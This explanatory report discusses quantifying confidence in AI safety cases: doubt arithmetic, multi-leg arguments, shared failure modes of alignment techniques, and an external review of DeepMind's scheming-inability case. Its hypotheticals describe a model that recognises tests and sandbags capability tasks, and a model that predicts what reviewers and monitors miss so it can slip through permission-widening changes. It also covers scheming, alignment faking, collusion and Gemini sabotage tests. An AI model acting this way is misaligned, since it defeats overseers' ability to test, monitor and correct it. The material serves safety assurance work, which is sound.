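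doubt(P) ≤ doubt(C₁) + doubt(C₂) + … + doubt(Cₙ)

This holds no matter how the claims depend on one another. Applying it at every step shows that doubt in the top claim is at most the sum of the doubts in the *leaf claims*, the claims at the bottom of the diagram.

Suppose M's case has twelve leaf claims, counting side claims, and the company is 99% confident in each. The doubts add up to 12%, so the company can be sure only that the top claim is at least 88% likely to be true. If the leaf claims are independent, it can multiply their probabilities, but this raises the figure only to about 88.6% (0.99¹²). The probability of severe harm is at most 12% and may be lower, because a leaf claim can be false without any harm following.

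A stricter target, such as keeping doubt in the top claim below 1 in 10,000, would require the company to keep doubt in each of the twelve leaf claims to about 1 in 120,000. Nobody could justify that figure for a claim like "the testers drew out M's full ability".

Real cases are also much larger than this one. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) found an average of 110 items of evidence in six published cases. With 99% confidence in each of 110 leaf claims, the doubts add up to 110%, so the rule guarantees no minimum confidence in the top claim. Multiplying the 110 confidence values together gives 33%.

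Bloomfield and Rushby point out that removing a whole branch of an argument raises the confidence given by both calculations. If M's developer deleted three leaf claims about the advice M gives employees, the guaranteed figure would rise from 88% to 91%. A reviewer should notice that the remaining claims no longer imply the top claim, but couldn't tell this from the figure. In August 2025 Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending either calculation for general use.

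### The 2025 method

In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) treat doubt about a parent claim as a set of concerns, each a way the claim could be false, and estimate how much of that set the smaller claims supporting it remove. The formula depends on how the smaller claims are related. In the table, c is confidence in a smaller claim, d is doubt in it and w is its share of the total risk. The results are for their example of three smaller claims with confidence 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80.

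| How the smaller claims are related | Confidence in the parent claim | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | At least 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + d₃) | 0.55 |
| Each builds on the ones before it | c₁ × P(C₂ given C₁) × P(C₃ given C₁ and C₂) | 0.76 |
| Each covers a separate part of the concerns | w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + w₃c₃ | 0.865 |
| One removes every concern that the others remove | At least the largest of c₁, c₂ and c₃ | 0.90 |
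| Each addresses all the concerns, independently | 1 − (d₁ × d₂ × d₃) | 0.997 |

The second result uses conditional probabilities of 0.89 and 0.95, and the third uses weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. In every case, the assessor multiplies the result by confidence in the side claim. The last formula applies when different lines of argument support the same claim.

The same three starting figures can therefore give an overall confidence anywhere from 55% to 99.7%. A reviewer who sees a high number should first check which formula the assessor chose and why.

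Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the third formula with a system that has two hazards. They divide the concerns into hazard 1 alone, hazard 2 alone and everything else, with 60%, 30% and 10% of the risk. Confidence in the three matching claims is 90%, 95% and 80%:

(0.60 × 0.90) + (0.30 × 0.95) + (0.10 × 0.80) = 0.905

They are 99% confident in the side claim that the three parts are separate and complete, which brings the result down to 89.6%. The sum of doubts would guarantee only 64% confidence.

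The average of 90.5% is higher than the 80% for one of its parts. Averaging makes sense if only one of the three situations will arise, as when an aircraft lands either in fog or in clear air. But engineers will use M's commands, code and advice during the same three months, and severe harm from any of them would make the top claim false. If the company were only 80% confident that M's advice would cause no severe harm, it could be at most 80% confident in the top claim. The sum of doubts is therefore safer for a split like this one.

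### A trial on an AI safety case

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* reports an attempt to put numbers into Goemans and colleagues' template for cyberattacks. The researchers had no time to recruit experts for the estimates, so they simulated a panel. They followed the *Delphi method*, in which experts give separate estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own.

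The panel consisted of fifty copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small model that is now long out of date. Each copy played one of forty roles, such as an economist or a policy analyst. The copies answered for up to five rounds and stopped early if the standard deviation of their estimates fell below 10 percentage points. The final figure was an average that gave more weight to copies whose answers had changed little between rounds.

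The researchers first tested the panel on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The outcomes were known, but people had posted the questions after the model's training data ended. The panel's probabilities were closer to how often the events actually happened than those of the site's human forecasters.

They then asked the panel about the template's eight defeaters. Seven got the high estimates mentioned earlier, but the eighth, that a model might scheme to get around fine-tuning, got only 19%. Over ten runs, the standard deviation for each defeater was between 4 and 7 points. The researchers treat this consistency as an advantage, and it does let an outsider reproduce the figures. But fifty copies of one model have the same blind spots, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among fifty people. Success on Metaculus is also limited support, because people could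 later check the events in those questions but can't easily check whether a model would have schemed.

The paper also calculated confidence in its seven-day claim about detecting a new attack and shutting the model down, using illustrative figures instead of the panel's. Confidence was 48% in detection, 81% in revising the safety case and 56% in shutting the model down. Confidence in a side claim, that the three steps would follow one another without delay, was 80%. Multiplying the four figures gave 17%, and adding up the doubts instead left zero confidence. To reach 95%, the developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven elements beneath the claim.

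The newer method doesn't improve this result. Bloomfield and Rushby reworked the example and concluded that each step depends on the success of the one before, so multiplying is exactly right. They got 22% without the side claim.

The low figure came from made-up inputs, but realistic ones would be hard to find. For example, the argument depends partly on executives shutting the model down when the protocol requires it, despite the cost to the company, and assessors can only guess whether they would. Assessors also have no standard for how much confidence is enough. The paper concludes that the numbers are useful for comparing arguments but not as an absolute measure of confidence. It cites interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 viewed quantitative methods negatively and only one viewed them positively.

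The researchers did find a use for rough numbers in deciding which defeaters to investigate first. They would begin with any defeater that threatens the logic of the argument. Next come those that would require the widest changes to the system or the case if they turned out to be true. The team then ranks the rest by a score:

score = [(weight × probability) + (weight × impact)] / (weight × effort)

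*Probability* is the chance that the defeater holds, *impact* is how much refuting it would raise confidence in the top claim, and *effort* is a relative estimate of the work involved. Each has its own weight, and in the paper's example all the weights are 1. The doubt that monitoring would miss new attacks has a probability of 0.75, an impact of 0.08 and an effort of 0.6, so it scores 1.38. The doubt that executives would ignore the shutdown protocol scores 0.85, so the team would investigate it second.

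Adding probability to impact is questionable, because a defeater that is 90% likely but has no impact would score higher than one that takes as much work but is 30% likely and has an impact of 0.5. Multiplying the two would avoid this. The paper does note that the impact figures in its example are about a tenth the size of the probabilities, and it advises teams to test how much the ranking depends on the weights.

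### Counterexamples from NASA

Graydon and Holloway (2016) reviewed twelve techniques in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, written for NASA. A technique's proposers had usually supported it with one worked example that gave a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway changed these examples and got implausible answers from nine of the techniques. Two of the other three had no example they could reproduce, and the last had an example that didn't suit this kind of test.

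One of their altered arguments covers 21 hazards. When they replaced good evidence about one hazard with very bad evidence, the score for the whole case fell only from 0.801 to 0.765, and the case still passed. When they then counted 19 of the well-controlled hazards as a single hazard, the score dropped to 0.079, although neither the system nor what anyone knew about it had changed.

In another example, the assessor is originally 85% confident that a hazard list is complete, and the technique gives 89.5% confidence that the system is safe. When Graydon and Holloway cut confidence in the list to 0.1%, confidence in safety fell only to 86.4%.

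Bloomfield and Rushby reply that under Assurance 2.0, reviewers must accept the argument as logically sound before anyone calculates a number. A claim with very bad evidence would fail that review. Their method also multiplies by confidence in the side claim, so 85% confidence in the hazard list would give 76.5% confidence in safety, and 0.1% would give almost none.

This deals with the extreme counterexamples but not milder ones. Bloomfield and Rushby's example includes a claim at 80%, which must have passed the logical review. If twenty claims at 99% and one at 80% have equal weights, their average is 98%, and an executive who sees only the average won't know that one claim is much weaker.

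Graydon and Holloway found that none of the techniques has a trustworthy source for the figures assessors must supply, and that few proposals explain how to turn the result into a decision. They also warn that a precise figure can persuade people more than a verbal judgement based on the same evidence. They conclude that there is "no plausible justification" for relying on these techniques to decide which critical systems to deploy.

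Graydon and Holloway also doubted that the techniques would be practical for large arguments. Diemert and Weber have since estimated that quantifying an argument of about 350 nodes would take 13 to 26 hours, depending on the technique, if software fills in sensible defaults. That is practical, but they assume an average of five minutes for each item of evidence. That is long enough to check that someone approved a document, but not to judge how well the testers drew out M's abilities.

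### What the numbers are for

Assurance 2.0 gives numbers a minor role. Bloomfield and Rushby say the absolute values "carry little significance". The calculation is meant for comparing two versions of an argument or deciding where more evidence would help most.

Bloomfield and Rushby give an example of software testing modelled with a *Bayesian belief network*, a diagram of uncertain quantities in which the probability of one depends on others. In their model, faulty software passed its tests 33% of the time, partly because the method for judging test results was poor. If the developers first made sure that the specification was easy to test against, the figure fell to 13%. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that the inputs were "plucked from the air", but the exercise still revealed a fixable weakness. M's grading script is a similar weakness.

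They also give a historical example of each mistake. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways, which contributed to the failure. Before the Challenger disaster, engineers worried about how seals would perform in the cold, but managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the uncertainty.

If a decision requires a probability, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend stating it in the top claim. M's developer could claim that "the probability of severe harm is below 1 in 10,000" and would then need evidence and a theory of reliability to support that figure. This is harder than adding up doubts about a claim that contains no number, but it gives reviewers a theory they can challenge.

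### Hazards that nobody has listed

Every calculation described here starts from the claims in the diagram, so a hazard that nobody has listed adds nothing to the total doubt. Suppose the company is 99.9% confident that each of its nine routes to severe harm is closed. The doubts add up to 0.9%, which is an upper limit on the risk if the list is complete. But that total leaves out the release tool that treats M's documentation as instructions, because nobody listed that hazard.

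Assessors have to account for the remaining risk in the side claim that the list is complete, or in a residual doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby let a residual doubt represent a "missing or unknown subcase" and let assessors give it a probability. In their example with two hazards, they assign 10% of the risk to everything else. The arithmetic is easy once someone has chosen such a figure, but the method doesn't supply one.

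They also give a formula for the total risk R when the argument itself may be wrong:

R = (p × R₁) + ((1 − p) × R₂)

Here p is the probability that the argument is correct, R₁ is the risk if it is correct, and R₂ is the risk without it. Suppose the only way M's argument could be wrong is that its list is incomplete, and the company is 90% confident that the list is complete. The risk of severe harm is 1 in 10,000 if the list is complete and 1 in 100 if it isn't:

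R = (0.9 × 0.0001) + (0.1 × 0.01) = 0.00109

This is about 1 in 900, and more than nine-tenths of it comes from the possibility that the list is incomplete.

To reserve probability for unlisted hazards, the company therefore has to estimate how likely the list is to be incomplete and how dangerous that would be. The best evidence would be a record of how often comparable deployments led to severe harm from something the safety case had left out. Suppose the company wants to keep the total risk below 1 in 10,000 and reserves half of that for unlisted hazards. To be 95% confident that the risk from unlisted hazards is below 1 in 20,000, it would need about 60,000 comparable deployments in which they caused no severe harm. No developer has such a record, and a new model may not be comparable with earlier ones. The reserve would also halve the doubt allowed for each of the twelve leaf claims,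 to 1 in 240,000.

The company would also need a rule for changing the reserve. When someone discovers the tenth route and closes it, it would be safer to raise the reserve until a new search, preferably by different people, finds nothing more. There is one fewer unlisted hazard, but the discovery also shows that the first search was worse than the company thought. As with the threshold for residual doubts, the company should settle this rule in advance.

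Even invented figures can help the company decide what to work on. If it had perfect evidence that every listed route was closed, R₁ would be zero, but the total risk would still be 1 in 1,000. If it instead restricted M's setting enough to cut the risk with an incomplete list from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, the total would fall to about 1 in 5,300.

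## Supporting one claim with several different lines of argument

When one argument leaves too much doubt about a claim, a developer can add another. Safety engineers call the result a *multi-leg argument*, and each line of argument is a leg. For example, a developer might claim that M will not get past the company's access controls during the three months. One leg is that M can't do it, since it failed all 40 access-control tasks. Another is that M wouldn't try, since it took none of the opportunities to misbehave in the behaviour tests. Either leg would be enough to support the claim if it were sound.

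Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, describe a leg as evidence and assumptions that together support a claim at some level of confidence. They found very different designs in use. A UK defence standard suggested one leg of logical proof and one of statistical testing. For protection software at the Sizewell B nuclear power station, one leg was about the quality of the development process and the other about the finished product. Sometimes the only difference between legs is that separate teams analyse the same evidence without talking to each other.

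Legs can also start from different points. In *The future of goal-based assurance cases*, Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra describe justifications that start from safety claims, accepted standards or known vulnerabilities, and say that an author can combine them. For M, one team could work down from the top claim while another worked from a list of doubts. But if both teams used the same test reports, an error in those reports would mislead both.

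### Legs, subclaims and safeguards

On a diagram, two legs under a claim look like the parts of a decomposition. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015) calls legs "alternative" arguments and the parts of a decomposition "complementary" ones. If a company has both tested and formally verified a system, someone who loses all confidence in the tests still has the verification. In a decomposition, each smaller claim, such as those about M's commands, code and advice, covers only part of the larger one, so a strong argument about M's code can't make up for a weak one about its advice.

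Legs also differ from *defence in depth*, which means giving a system several safeguards so that one can fail without causing an accident. Those safeguards are part of the system, whereas legs are part of the argument. If the company restricts M's access and also monitors it, there are two safeguards, but a single argument based on one red-team exercise may support both. If two teams assess the same access controls by different methods, the argument has two legs but there is only one safeguard.

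Confusing the two can lead to a bad argument. Bloomfield and colleagues consider a system that needs only one of its two redundant subsystems, A and B, to be working. Arguing only that A works is not enough, because nobody knows in advance which subsystem will be working. The author has to show that the system is safe when only A works, when only B works and when both do, since the subsystems might interfere with each other.

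### What a shared cause does to the arithmetic

Suppose the company thinks that each of M's two legs has a 5% chance of being unsound. If the legs are independent, the chance that both are unsound is

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25%.

The claim might still be true in that case, so 0.25% is an upper limit on the doubt about it.

Now suppose there is a 2% chance that M recognises tests and acts differently in them. This would defeat both legs, because M might have failed the 40 tasks on purpose and ignored the opportunities to misbehave only because it recognised the tests. Keep the total doubt about each leg at 5%, and let x be the chance that a leg is unsound for some other reason when the shared cause is absent:

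0.02 + 0.98x = 0.05, so x ≈ 0.0306

joint doubt = 0.02 + (0.98 × 0.0306²) ≈ 0.021, or about 2.1%

This is more than eight times the figure for independent legs, and nearly all of it comes from the shared cause. Adding a third leg with the same 5% doubt and the same weakness would reduce the joint doubt only to 2.0%, as would improving the two original legs until each had 3% doubt. If the company instead halved the probability of the shared cause and left each leg at 5%, the joint doubt would fall to 1.2%.

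People seldom know how far two legs depend on each other, so Bloomfield and Rushby suggest trying different possibilities. In one of their examples, testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and static analysis (examining code without running it) gives 90%. If the legs were independent, together they would give 99.5% confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby then suppose that the assessor is only 90% confident that the legs are diverse and independent enough. Multiplying 99.5% by 90% gives 89.5%, so they conclude that diversity adds little here.

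That conclusion seems too pessimistic, since 89.5% is lower than the 95% from testing alone. Multiplying gives no credit at all to legs that turn out to be dependent. Yet by Bloomfield and Rushby's own formula for legs that overlap completely, the pair would still give at least 95%. Weighting the two possibilities gives

(0.90 × 0.995) + (0.10 × 0.95) = 0.9905,

or about 99%, provided that the doubt about diversity isn't also a reason to distrust the testing.

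### When the assumptions may be false

Bloomfield and Littlewood, who presented an earlier version of their paper in 2003, worked out how much a second leg helps when the assumptions behind each leg may be false. They start with a single leg. If a protection system handles 4,603 test demands without failing, an assessor can be 99% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands, assuming that the tests represent real use. Let a be the doubt that remains when the assumptions are true, and p the probability that they are false. If the assessor cautiously treats the claim as false whenever the assumptions are, then

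doubt with one leg ≤ a(1 − p) + p.

When a and p are both 1%, the doubt is about 2%. More testing reduces a, but the limit can never fall below p, so a second leg may be worth more than a longer test.

Now take two equally strong legs, and let r be the probability that the assumptions of both are false. If two sound legs count for no more than one, which is again cautious, then

doubt with two legs ≤ a(1 − r) + r.

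The table shows the results when a and p are both 10%.

| Legs | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| One leg | 81% |
| Two legs whose assumptions always fail together (r = 10%) | 81% |
| Two legs with r = 5% | 85.5% |
| Two legs with r = 1%, as for independent assumptions | 89.1% |
| Two legs whose assumptions never fail together (r = 0) | 90% |

Confidence cannot exceed 90% because the calculation assumes that two sound legs support the claim no more strongly than one. If two sound legs instead made the claim certain, confidence would be 97.2% with independent assumptions, though Bloomfield and Littlewood think this may be unrealistically optimistic.

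Combining legs of different kinds can give more confidence. A proof leaves no doubt if its assumptions are true, so if the chance that they are false (p) is 10%, the proof alone gives 90% confidence. Adding the testing leg raises this to 98.1% if the two legs' assumptions are independent. If the assumptions always failed together, the same formula would give 90%, and the testing would add nothing.

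Bloomfield and Littlewood don't expect the assumptions behind different legs to be independent. If a company finds that its tests didn't represent real use, it understood the system less well than it thought, so it should also worry about its specification. Someone writing a safety argument could look for assumptions that are unlikely to fail together, but these would probably have to be weaker, and each leg would then need more evidence. Even a whole scientific community may not be diverse enough. They cite a study which found that physicists were overconfident for more than a century about their measurements of constants such as the speed of light.

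### When good news lowers confidence

*The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) builds a fuller model with one verification leg and one testing leg. In the verification leg, engineers check mathematically that the software matches its specification, which may be wrong. The testing leg depends on an *oracle*, the method for deciding whether the software passed each test, and the oracle may be wrong too.

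Adding a second line of argument often reduces doubt about a claim. In one example, either argument alone leaves 12% doubt, and both together leave 4.5%. But that example's assumptions are unusually favourable, because the specification and the oracle are both wrong with probability 10%, whereas independent errors would coincide with probability 17.5%. In another example, the errors coincide 10% of the time instead of 4%. Verification alone leaves 12% doubt, testing alone 7.4%, and both together 6.2%.

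Littlewood and Wright also found a case in which a second leg does harm, even though it is reassuring by itself:

| Evidence | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 80.0% |
| Successful verification | 96.6% |
| 10,006 tests without a failure | 99.96% |
| Both | 96.7% |

Adding the verification to the tests raises the doubt from 0.04% to 3.3%. In this model, software always passes verification against a wrong specification but has less than a 1% chance of passing against a correct one, because hardly any software is free of faults. A pass is therefore a reason to suspect the specification. It is also a reason to suspect the oracle, because the two tend to be wrong together, and if the oracle is wrong, all 10,006 tests are worthless.

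Favourable evidence can lower confidence even in an argument with a single leg. In another example, 17,921 tests without a failure reduced confidence from 99.6% to 66.8%, because such a long run could also mean that the test oracle was missing failures.

These reversals occur when people would also expect a good result if an assumption were false, and that assumption is linked to others the claim depends on. Littlewood and Wright found the most striking cases by numerical search, and some of these start from beliefs that look unrealistic, such as near-certainty that the specification is right. They also assumed, pessimistically, that a wrong specification or oracle lets everything pass. They take no position on whether real experts would hold such beliefs, but they also found a milder reversal with less extreme figures when the two kinds of error were very closely linked.

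The order of the legs also matters. Littlewood and Wright found no case in which adding reassuring tests to reassuring verification lowered confidence, though in one example the gain was under 0.01 percentage points. For the stronger claim that the system never fails, they proved that, in their model, failure-free tests can't lower confidence. Adding a spare channel never makes a system less reliable if it needs only one working channel, but adding a leg to an argument may lower confidence in its claim.

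A reversal is easy to imagine for M. Suppose an ordinary model would get through a long series of behaviour tests without a single lapse only 10% of the time, while a model that recognises tests would always do so. M has no lapses. If the chance that M recognises tests was 2% beforehand, then afterwards

odds = (0.02 / 0.98) × (1 / 0.10) ≈ 0.20, or a probability of about 17%.

Recognising tests would also defeat the capability leg, so M's perfect behaviour has raised the probability of this shared cause of failure from 2% to 17%. These figures are invented, but the company could replace them by recording how often its earlier models lapsed in the same tests. It should do this before seeing M's results, while nobody has a reason to explain away a perfect record.

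### Whether every leg has to be sound

Bloomfield and colleagues join the lines of argument (legs) for a claim with "and", so that the claim is established only if every leg is sound. If the legs were joined with "or", an assessor who disliked one argument could turn to another. But they point out that the author could then establish the claim by developing only one leg, probably the easier one, which would leave the assessor with no alternative.

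They make an exception for templates. For example, a template could support the claim that a light bulb will last with either the fact that it is an LED or a label guaranteeing 10,000 hours, and only one of these branches will apply to a given bulb. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) is more permissive and allows "or" between independent branches of reasoning.

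Bloomfield and Rushby's newer method also requires every leg to be sound. It then calculates confidence by counting the concerns that the legs together remove, so a second leg can still raise confidence.

The "and" rule is hard to meet for a frontier model, where perhaps no leg of the argument is conclusive. Dung and Mai (2026) argue in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that no single technique can make an AI system safe enough to rule out catastrophe, so developers need several. If ten techniques each had a 10% chance of failing, the chance of all ten failing together would be one in ten billion if their failures were independent, but still 10% if they always failed together.

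The same reasoning applies to a portfolio of imperfect arguments. Four independent legs with 20% doubt each would leave 0.16% doubt overall. But if a shared cause with a 10% probability could defeat all four, they would leave about 10%, which is more than the 4% left by two independent legs of the same quality. So even if a portfolio is the best that anyone can offer for a frontier model, the number of legs is a poor guide to its strength.

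The "and" rule also gives an author an incentive to complete the case by deleting the weakest leg, since one open doubt is enough to block the claim. Deleting it may be the right decision, but it may also remove evidence that a reviewer would have found useful. Under "or", the author can keep the weak leg but has no reason to finish it.

For M, a reviewer could decide in advance how many legs the case needs, and the author could then make a modest claim for each one. The inability leg might claim only that "the chance that M can get past the access controls is at most 5%", which can be true even if the tests are imperfect. The legs would still be joined by "and", so each would have to be sound at its stated strength, but none would have to be conclusive. A side claim would state an upper limit on the probability that one cause defeats them all. This side claim would be the hardest part to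 support, but it would be visible to the reviewer.

### What the legs for M have in common

The company could offer four arguments that M's commands will not cause severe harm: M lacks the necessary abilities, the safeguards would stop it, it would not try, and monitoring would catch it in time. These draw on Clymer and colleagues' categories, with control divided into safeguards and monitoring. The table shows which assumptions each argument depends on.

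| Assumption | Inability | Safeguards | Trustworthiness | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M acts in tests as it does in use | Yes | If M played the attacker in trials | Yes | If M played the attacker in trials |
| The company knows the limits of M's abilities | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Engineers keep to the planned setting | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| M would not cause severe harm by accident | No | No | Yes | No |

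The arguments from inability and trustworthiness both depend on M acting in tests as it does in use, even though they seem very different. The other two arguments share this assumption only if the company used M itself as the attacker when it tried out the safeguards and the monitoring. Skilled people or another model could play the attacker instead, but their attacks would have to be at least as strong as any M could attempt, and the company can't judge that without knowing M's limits.

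Trustworthiness is the only leg that doesn't depend on those limits, so it seems the best one to combine with the safeguards. The combination would be stronger if some of the evidence for trustworthiness came from sources other than behaviour tests, such as how the company trained M. But trustworthiness offers no protection against accidents. If the claim covered M's writing as well as its commands, M's mistaken sentence in the documentation would have defeated all four legs, because writing it took no special ability or bad intention, and neither the safeguards nor the monitoring covered the release tool that acted on it.

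### Weaknesses that alignment techniques share

A developer might support the trustworthiness leg by citing several methods of *alignment*, meaning methods for making a model behave as people intend. Dung and Mai compared seven such techniques:

- *Human feedback* trains a model on people's ratings of its answers.
- *AI feedback* uses ratings from another model that follows written principles.
- *Weak-to-strong generalisation* trains a capable model under a less capable supervisor.
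- *Debate* has models argue opposite sides before a human judge.
- *Iterated amplification* has a person split hard tasks into easier ones for weaker models, then trains those models on the result.
- *Representation engineering* finds and alters the internal patterns linked to concepts such as honesty.
- *Scientist AI* is a proposed system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own.

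They then asked which techniques might fail under each of seven conditions, which they call *failure modes*.

| Failure mode | Techniques that Dung and Mai's table marks as vulnerable |
|---|---|
| Developers are unwilling or unable to bear the cost of safety | Iterated amplification, Scientist AI; debate unclear |
| Abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate; Scientist AI unclear |
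| Models start pretending to be aligned early in training | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |
| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate; Scientist AI unclear |
| Narrow training, such as on insecure code, causes broad misbehaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Judging a task is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
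| Good behaviour in training generalises dangerously | All except Scientist AI |

Dung and Mai tentatively conclude that the techniques share many failure modes and that catastrophic risk may therefore be much higher than it seems. The three that are easiest to adopt (human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation) share almost all of their failure modes, so relying on them alone would be risky. Dung and Mai think researchers should often prefer a technique with unusual weaknesses to a more reliable one that fails in the same conditions as the rest. They are most hopeful about combining debate with representation engineering, because few failure modes affect both, but it is still unclear whether the two are compatible.

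The analysis rests on the authors' judgement rather than experiments, and they call it exploratory. The table and the text are inconsistent in places. For instance, the table marks iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, while the text says it may be prone to both. Nobody can calculate a joint probability of failure from the table, because two techniques that share a weakness may still fail on different occasions. Cost also differs from the other failure modes, because a developer that adds representation engineering to debate still has to pay for the debate.

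Dung and Mai left out monitoring and safety evaluations, so their results apply mainly to the argument that M is trustworthy. If the company cited human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation as three separate lines of argument, a reviewer should count them as little more than one.

### One unforeseen ability

Suppose M is very good at predicting what the company's code reviewers will notice. Nobody had listed this ability, so nobody tested for it. M could propose a change that widens its own permissions, written so that a reviewer approves it. It would then not need to break through the controls that stopped it in the 40 tasks.

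The test results would still be accurate, but the inability leg would fail because the tasks didn't include this way round the controls. The safeguards leg would fail because code review is one of the safeguards. Monitoring would fail too if the company had built its monitor from examples that reviewers had flagged, since M could also predict what such a monitor would miss. The trustworthiness leg might still hold, because having an ability doesn't mean M would misuse it. But if the same reviewers had graded the behaviour tests, they might have missed some of M's lapses.

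Multiplying the doubts about the four legs would have treated this as four independent failures. The company could look for shared causes by asking an outside team to think of one discovery about M that would defeat as many legs as possible. The team might not think of this ability, but it could notice that all four legs rely on the same reviewers. The company could then give the behaviour tests to different graders and block M from proposing any change to its own permissions, however harmless the change looks.

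## What a defeater-based review of a published AI safety case found

An outside team like the one suggested for M has reviewed a real safety case. In April 2026, six people led by Stephen Barrett published *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, in which they used Assurance 2.0 to look for defeaters in Google DeepMind's case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Google DeepMind's argument

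Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the case in May 2025, in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. They argued that the model couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, which let them avoid the harder task of showing that its goals were good. The argument has two branches:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness.
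2. The model lacks at least one of these.

Write H for "the model could cause severe harm", S for "it has top human-level stealth" and A for "it has basic situational awareness". The argument is then

H implies (S and A)

not S or not A

therefore not H.

This form is valid, so any dispute has to be about the premises. To support the first premise, Phuong and colleagues cited experts who think scheming requires situational awareness, and compared the model with an employee. They reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging their company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill to succeed.

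They used sixteen tests for the second premise, five of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. In one stealth test, the model handles customer support tickets and can resolve more of them by breaking company rules, if an overseer doesn't catch it. Many of the awareness tests check whether the model detects that its own settings are limiting it. For example, it may have to turn off a filter for swear words before it can write an angry email.

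Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) gives results from 50 attempts at each test. It counts two of the five stealth tests as solved, with success rates of about 44% and 35%, similar to human performance. It also counts two of the eleven awareness tests as solved, but the model never succeeded on eight of them. Its best result on the awareness tests was 42%, on one that required it to give itself access to more tools. The second premise therefore rested mainly on the awareness results, and the report also attributes the low risk to limited situational awareness.

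Phuong and colleagues listed several ways their argument could fail. A model might write code that no reviewer could understand, act faster than people could respond, or have more opportunities to do harm than an employee has. Companies might oversee models less strictly than they oversee staff, to save money or because the models produce so much code. The tests might be too hard or too specific, and the human scores were few and noisy. Sandbagging or weak prompting might also have hidden what the model could do. Phuong and colleagues considered these defeaters important but still expected the case to hold in the near future.

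### Four person-months of review

The reviewers each worked on the case for about a day a week over three months, which came to roughly four person-months in total. This is a little less than the 92 working days that four engineers spent on the CERN case, which they had to write from scratch. Between them, the reviewers had experience of safety assurance, AI governance, machine learning and AI evaluation, though some had never worked on a safety case before. Phuong clarified the intended meaning of the top claim before they started, and Google DeepMind had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers had no other contact with the company.

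The reviewers studied the method first. Each then read the case alone and wrote down doubts, so that nobody's first impressions would influence the others. They then checked the scope and logic of the case, drew a model of the system and worked out four routes to severe harm. Two members went through the argument claim by claim, each taking one branch and then criticising the other's work. The team also weighed the evidence, searched for counter-examples and wrote counter-cases. Throughout, they tried to show that the system was *not* safe to deploy, as Nancy Leveson recommends, to offset the authors' confirmation bias.

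The claim-by-claim check produced a list of twenty defeaters, and the reviewers marked those that Google DeepMind had already noted.

| Part of the argument | Already noted by Google DeepMind | Added by the reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| The top claim | 0 | 1 |
| Severe harm needs both stealth and awareness | 5 | 6 |
| The model lacks at least one of them | 5 | 3 |

Like the Baconian counts, these totals depend on how someone divides up the doubts. They still suggest that the authors had found most of the problems with their own tests, while the outsiders contributed more on what severe harm requires. One doubt the outsiders added, that the pass mark for the awareness tests was arbitrary, was not entirely new, since Phuong and colleagues had already called their thresholds "somewhat arbitrary".

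When the reviewers pooled their notes from the first reading, many of the later criticisms were already there, and it was clear to them that the case was incomplete. Members with more experience of AI and safety assurance had noticed more. But they had all studied Assurance 2.0 the week before, so the notes don't show what they would have found without it. Most of the four person-months seems to have gone into making doubts precise and finding evidence for them.

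Some doubts from the first reading also got lost. At the end, the reviewers found four significant points that they had never developed:

- The case was about whether the model *can* scheme, and not whether it tends to.
- It treated the ability to scheme as all or nothing.
- A model doesn't need stealth if nobody is monitoring it effectively.
- The argument relied on human oversight, so it looked more like a control argument than an inability argument.

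*Testing Gemini Models for Scheming Tendencies* has since examined the first of these directly. Gemini models sometimes committed sabotage in the tests, and removing phrases such as "sandboxed environment" reduced it. Results like these are relevant to an argument that a model is trustworthy, but they can't support the claim that it is unable to cause harm.

### Scope and undefined terms

Phuong and colleagues didn't say how much harm counted as severe. In a separate paper, Google DeepMind had described severe harms as serious enough to "significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers replied that a developer has to define the property it claims to have established. To continue the review, they chose their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

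The reviewers couldn't tell what "internal deployment" covered either. It might have meant Google DeepMind alone, or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Chrome. A flaw introduced in one of those products could affect billions of people. The reviewers were also unsure whether the claim covered harm from mistakes, or from a scheming model combined with a malicious employee.

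The word "model" was ambiguous too, since it could include the surrounding tools, memory and safeguards. The reviewers drew their own diagram of a typical deployment with eleven components, from the person who sets the task to the incident response procedure. They say Google DeepMind's tests examined only one of these, the language model itself. This slightly overstates the problem because, according to the technical report, the model had scaffolding to help it reason and plan during the tests. But that scaffolding wouldn't give the model the stored context and permissions it might have in deployment.

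A careful top-down check would have found nearly all of these gaps. Kelly's first two steps, stating the top claim and its context, are meant to prevent them. A reviewer can notice that "severe harm" has no definition, or that a reader can't tell which company the deployment covers, without imagining an accident.

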